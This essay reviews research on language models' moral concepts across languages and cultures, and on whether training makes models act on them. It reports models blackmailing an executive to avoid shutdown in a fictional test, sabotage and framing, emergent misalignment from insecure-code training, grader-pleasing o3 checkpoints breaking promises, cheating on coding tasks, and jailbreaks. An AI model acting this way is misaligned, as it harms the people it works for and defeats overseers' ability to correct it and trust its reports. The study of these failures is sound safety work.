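A concept of harm should not depend on the language of the question. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving 13 open models moral problems in six languages. One set of problems had answers from speakers of each language, which avoids translation errors. The F1 score for agreement with those answers was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

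The models may score low in Arabic and Hindi because they understand those languages less well, not because they have different moral concepts in them. Testing reading comprehension on the same texts would separate the two explanations. *One Model, Many Morals* found less variation in the reasons the best model gave, which were mostly about consequences in every language except Hindi, where duty was more common. But a model's stated reasons may not have determined its verdict.

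*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) also points out that most such tests change the language of the problem and the language the model reasons in at the same time, or vary only the prompt. A model that misjudges a Hindi story might have misread it, or understood it but reasoned differently in Hindi. Asking it to read in Hindi and reason in English would help show which.

Farid and colleagues also searched one model's training data for passages that matched its answers. Exact matches made up only about 3% of the words in its English answers, so the model was not simply copying its moral reasoning, although it could still have paraphrased familiar arguments.

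Models also tend to favour some cultures' values over others. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave two surveys of moral values to ten Chinese and ten American models and compared their answers with those of thousands of people in both countries. Every model's answers were closer to the Americans'. On the World Values Survey, which asks whether actions such as divorce and euthanasia can be justified, the models' similarity score was 0.30 higher with American respondents than with Chinese ones. This gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones.

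The other survey, a questionnaire based on Moral Foundations Theory, is harder to interpret because even the average Chinese answer was slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's. The models' answers leaned further towards the American ones than this would explain, but the World Values Survey is better evidence.

Other studies have found that models understate the differences between countries. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) reports that models overestimate both how much countries agree and how acceptable people find most actions. In *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025), no model matched survey answers well in every country, and some models' predictions were negatively correlated with those of others. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey of the field,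 describes a similar loss of variation within populations. Larger models match people's average choices about whom a self-driving car should save, but they make those choices almost every time, while people are more divided.

These surveys measure how much weight a model gives to each value, not whether it has an accurate concept of that value. A model could have an accurate concept of loyalty and still answer like someone who puts fairness first. If models stored each community's weights separately from the shared concepts and could readily switch between them, telling a model that it was Chinese should make it answer like a Chinese respondent. Haslett and colleagues found that this had little effect. On the World Values Survey, matching the model's stated nationality to the respondent's raised the similarity between the two by 0.038, and matching the language raised it by 0.042.

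This counts against the idea that models can easily adopt another community's values, but it doesn't show that they lack information about those values. Chatbot training may have taught them to answer the same way whatever nationality the prompt assigns. Researchers could test this by asking a base model to continue an interview with a Chinese respondent, and by probing a chat model for the typical Chinese answer while it gives an American one.

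## Whether training makes language models act on the values they represent

In one fictional test, a language model working as a company's email assistant learns from emails that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Models from several developers sometimes threatened to expose him. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes typical reasoning from a model that did. The model wrote that using the affair as leverage "could be considered blackmail", then went ahead because a shutdown would end its mission. It could evidently apply the concept of blackmail to its own situation, but doing so did not stop it from making the threat.

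Developers try to prevent this with further training after text prediction. Some of it trains the model on examples of good answers. The rest is mostly reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The grader may be a person, another model or a program that runs tests. Both kinds shape behaviour, but neither specifies which internal concept the behaviour should depend on.

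### Two rules that fit the same feedback

Suppose a developer trains a model to repair faulty programs and to report whether each repair worked. An automated grader runs some tests on the program and marks the report as right or wrong. The model could learn to report the truth or to report whatever the grader will mark as right.

| Situation | Number of tasks | True report | Report the grader rewards |
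|---|---|---|---|
| The repair works | 700 | "It works" | "It works" |
| The repair fails and the tests detect it | 280 | "It failed" | "It failed" |
| The repair fails but the tests miss it | 20 | "It failed" | "It works" |

On the first 980 tasks, honesty and pleasing the grader produce identical reports, so no amount of feedback on them can favour one rule over the other. The model's inductive bias determines which it learns. If training includes the other 20 tasks, honesty earns 980 points and pleasing the grader earns 1,000, so the feedback favours pleasing the grader.

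Wentworth was hopeful because a model that already has a concept of human values could score well just by using it. But a model can also have a concept of its grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) argues that the user, the developer and the grader are all natural abstractions for a capable model, because each plays a large part in its situation. If so, the natural abstraction hypothesis implies that a model could easily learn to act on either concept. *Alignment By Default* also concedes that most training objectives differ so much from human values that even a little data would reveal the difference.

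### Bad code and bad character

Some of the best evidence that training can tie a model's behavior to a general moral concept comes from training that made models behave worse. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with an undisclosed security hole. They then asked the model eight selected questions unrelated to code. It gave malicious or power-seeking answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. Zershaaneh Qureshi's introduction to an interview with Owain Evans, whose team did the work, mentions a model that suggested stealing cargo from ships and one that put Hitler's cabinet on the guest list for a historical dinner party.

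In a control experiment, the user explained that the insecure code was for a computer security class. Training on these examples produced almost no bad answers to other questions, even though the code was the same. The effect therefore depended on the assistant wronging the user, which is hard to explain unless the model represents something like wrongdoing.

Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues investigated why the change spreads, using models trained to give bad medical advice. They could train a model to give bad medical advice and behave well elsewhere, but only by penalising changes to its answers on other topics. Without the penalty, the model behaved worse in general, which fitted the training data with a smaller adjustment to the parameters than the change confined to medical advice. They also calculated a direction from the activations of one misaligned model and removed it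 from models trained on other kinds of bad advice. Those models then behaved much better, so the different kinds of training had evidently relied on some of the same internal mechanisms.

That machinery may represent a type of character rather than a concept of bad conduct. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) compared sparse autoencoder features in GPT-4o before and after such training. In ordinary text, the feature that best indicated misalignment responds to the speech of morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original model produced bad answers, and weakening it in misaligned models reduced them.

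An engineer who hides a flaw in a customer's code doesn't necessarily admire Hitler, but a stock villain might do both. The strange mixture of answers fits a model acting like a villain better than one acting like a dishonest engineer. Acting like a villain would also require only a rough contrast between good and bad characters, not separate concepts of fairness, loyalty and other values.

The attachment is also easy to change in either direction. The OpenAI researchers reversed the misalignment with a few hundred examples of good answers. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that the models' descriptions of themselves change along with their behaviour. A developer therefore needs little data to restore good behaviour, but a small amount of bad data can also undo it.

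### Teaching reasons as well as actions

Kutasov and colleagues wanted good conduct to spread in the same way. They measured how often Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in three fictional scenarios, then trained copies of the model on different data.

| Training data | Tokens | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
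| Similar scenarios in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about ethics in the answers | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice examples differ a lot from the test, in which the model acts on its own, uses tools, and has its own goals at stake. In the examples, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and the model only discusses what the user should do. Yet training on these examples worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that closely resembled the test.

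Most of the benefit came from one step in preparing the advice, in which Claude rewrote each answer to agree better with the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, misbehaviour was 19%, barely below the starting rate. So the benefit depended heavily on the content of the answers, and practice at discussing dilemmas was not enough.

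Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of the tests, yet it wrote the advice itself, and training on that advice nearly eliminated the misbehaviour. It must already have had much of the relevant moral knowledge, although the instructions and the constitution supplied some of it. This is good evidence that the training changed how the model used its concepts more than it added new ones.

The advice-trained model also did best overall on a separate automated audit for a wider range of misconduct. Training on scenarios like the test reduced misconduct on the test without a matching improvement on such audits. Anthropic had trained a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, this way. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods.

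In a second set of experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on documents about the constitution and stories of AI systems behaving admirably, then on ordinary conversations. The rate of blackmail was 19%, compared with 65% without the documents and stories. Many of the stories described events no more dramatic than a difficult conversation with a user. In related experiments, the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at making the model harmless.

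Kutasov and colleagues offer an explanation similar to the villain one. They suspect that the model treats the test as the start of a dramatic story and acts as AI characters in fiction tend to. In one version of the sabotage scenario, Sonnet 4 behaved better when the scenario's AI was called Claude than when it had another name. The stories may therefore have changed which character the model plays, without connecting its actions more closely to concepts such as harm. Models trained on the constitution also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they think themselves, so they had not fully adopted the character either.

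The training may instead have taught the model to recognize ethical dilemmas. All three scenarios contain an obvious temptation, and a model that learned to stop and reason when it encounters one might do no better when the harm is less obvious. Kutasov and colleagues tested the model's conduct but did not trace its internal causes, so their results don't show which explanation is correct.

Other researchers at Anthropic are more pessimistic about how well such training generalizes. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is an overall judgement about current methods, so it deserves less weight than a controlled comparison. It is also consistent with Kutasov and colleagues' findings, since the most obvious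 training method in their study was the one that generalized badly.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide evidence on the other side in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents develop training methods against ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But a new test for deception resembles the old one much more than blackmail resembles giving advice. The study shows that training can reduce a failure developers already know how to measure, which is easier than preventing one they have not thought of.

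### When the grader decides

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for the substitute in the repair example. They used four checkpoints, copies of o3 that OpenAI saved during a reinforcement-learning run. The run trained the model's capabilities and included no safety training, so the results do not describe the released o3.

The researchers trained the checkpoints on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents so that the model came to believe the claims about what its grader wants. Just telling the model would not work well, because it might suspect a test. In one of the researchers' examples, a model says it should side with users because graders will reward that.

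Each comparison used two copies of the model. One was trained on documents saying that the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer the opposite style, and the other on documents with these preferences reversed. A model that follows the grader will write in different styles in the two cases, and the size of the difference measures how much the grader's preference affects its code. The documents gave users the opposite preference because a helpful model that learned only the grader's preference might infer that users share it.

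On average across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader. When the documents described conflicts among users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law, without a grader, the differences changed little during training.

The researchers then replaced code style with honesty. In this test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needs to finish its task. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse.

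| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 9% is as informative as the 87% because it shows that the late checkpoint had learned what keeping a promise involved and nearly always kept its promise when it believed the grader would reward doing so. Reinforcement learning had left the concept of honesty intact, but whether the model acted on it now depended heavily on what it believed about the grader. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar result.

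The change could also arise because later checkpoints absorb the documents better, or because they reason for longer and so recall the documents more often. The comparisons without a grader are weaker evidence against better absorption than they seem. If a model slightly prefers the grader but has no preference between users and the law, better absorption will magnify only its preference for the grader. Højmark and colleagues examined these explanations separately and found that none adequately accounts for the change.

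They also tested their method on models they had trained to please a known party. The method usually identified the right party, but the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. Part of a gap in the grader's favour may therefore come from the method or from the original model, which already leaned that way. This is less of a problem when comparing checkpoints than when judging the size of a single gap.

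Another check used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tasks. In one, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 percentage points before the training to 86. In the other, it rose only from 2 to 15. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the study, that these results match Redwood's own view of how thoroughly each model had learned to cheat.

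Even a large gap does not show why a model follows the grader. The model might value approval for its own sake, or seek approval so that developers leave some other goal unchanged. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives similar to reward-seeking are at least as plausible as reward-seeking itself and carry different risks. These motives might all produce the same gap while the grader is present but lead to different behaviour once it is gone.

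### What jailbreaks are evidence of

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chatbot to fulfil a request it would normally refuse. *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* (2026) argues that jailbreaks are a fair test of whether models readily adopt human values. The rule against helping people cause serious harm is simple and appears throughout human writing. Developers have trained models on it for years and have strong commercial reasons to succeed, so if any value is easy to instil, this one should be. Yet people keep finding prompts that defeat the training, sometimes just by changing the language or format of a request. The essay concludes that models understand the rule but have learned to refuse in response to narrower cues.

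One reply is that a language model can play many characters, and that some jailbreaks replace the well-behaved assistant with another character. On this view, the assistant's values may be fine, but a different character is answering. Andreoletti, defending the essay's argument, answers that the safety of the whole model is what matters. For alignment to be easy, training would have to produce a good character and also keep it in control when users try to replace it.

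Another reply is that someone can be fooled without having bad values. Some jailbreaks tell a false story in which helping would be right. These work only because the model responds to moral reasons, so they are evidence that it uses a moral concept but accepts false claims too easily. This explanation doesn't cover jailbreaks made of apparently meaningless text, which tell no story that would justify helping. Rewording a carefully tuned jailbreak also tends to weaken it, which suggests that the exact words often matter as well as the story.

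The essay's argument is strongest where only a request's language or format changes, since neither should affect whether the request is harmful. But jailbreakers search for prompts that work, so their successes show that failures exist but are little evidence of how common they are in ordinary use. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (2025) considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. Both judgements can be right. ESM-2 predicts contacts well in natural proteins and fails when someone renames the amino acids, but some chatbot users are looking for changes to a prompt that cause the same kind of failure.

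### Editing harm, refusal and the grader

A jailbreak could succeed because the model no longer represents the request as harmful, or because the model complies despite representing it as harmful. To distinguish these cases, Jiachen Zhao and colleagues examined models' activations and found one direction for harmfulness and a different one for refusal (*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, 2025). Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction led models to treat harmless requests as harmful. Pushing them along the refusal direction tended to make models refuse without changing their judgement of the request.

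With some jailbreaks, the refusal signal fell while the model still represented the request as harmful. In those cases, the essay is right that the model has the concept but fails to act on it. The steering result also shows that the representation of harmfulness can influence what a model does, unlike the representation of energy in the pendulum network, which had almost no effect on the next state.

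Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, traced in more detail how a model's detection of harm affects its behaviour. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it got all of them right. When they added a sentence saying that the user planned to do something harmful with the answer, its accuracy fell to 48.1%. Features that detect harm interacted with a refusal feature and drew attention away from the correct option. Suppressing that refusal feature alone brought accuracy back to 93%.

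The result is preliminary, and the edit changed refusal, not harm itself. The 48.1% figure is close to the 50% expected from guessing between two options, so the harmful sentence may have disrupted the model's choice without making it deliberately withhold the answer. Still, the experiment identifies a way that detecting harm changes an answer.

Anthropic has made a similar edit to the rival concept, a model's representation of the grader. Højmark and colleagues report that steering Claude Fable 5 against this representation changed its behaviour and lowered the reward it earned in training. There is therefore causal evidence that concepts of harm and of the grader both affect behaviour, though it comes from different models and tasks.

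None of these experiments edits a concept such as fairness or loyalty and then measures what a model does in a practical task. Researchers could try this with the models that Kutasov and colleagues trained, by deleting a direction for harm from the advice-trained model and repeating the blackmail test. If blackmail returned, and deleting random directions of the same size had no such effect, the training had probably made the model's behavior depend on that concept. If nothing changed, the villain-and-hero explanation would become more likely, although the model might also hold copies of the concept elsewhere.

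### How well the physics comparison holds

The o3 results fit Liao and Cao's conclusion that the training objective determines whether a network uses a quantity it encodes. Reinforcement learning rewarded whatever the grader scored highly, and the model's behaviour came to depend more on its beliefs about the grader. The weak effect of training on scenarios like the blackmail test also fits this conclusion, because a narrow objective changed behaviour mainly in a narrow range of situations.

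Emergent misalignment and the advice experiments are harder to reconcile with it. No training example rewarded GPT-4o for praising Hitler, and none of the advice examples rewarded Sonnet 4 for declining to blackmail anyone. In both cases, training on one task changed how the model behaved in others. This was unlikely in the physics experiments, because Liao and Cao's extra heads left the original model unchanged. A language model uses the same parameters to write code, give advice and act as an agent, so a change that helps with one can affect them all.

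The villain feature in GPT-4o is an ambiguous counterexample to the prediction that a model's use of a moral concept depends on what its training rewards. Raising the feature changed the model's answers on many topics, but OpenAI had already trained the model to behave well on a wide range of topics. Making the same edit in a base model would be a better test.

A more important difference for alignment is that a language model can learn about graders from text and from its own training. The objective is therefore one of the concepts it can act on, whereas a pendulum network has no representation of the procedure that scores its predictions. If a physics network relies on the wrong quantity, researchers can add examples on which that quantity gives the wrong answer. Højmark and colleagues warn that this may fail for a model that does whatever its grader rewards, because the new examples may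 only teach it what the grader now rewards.
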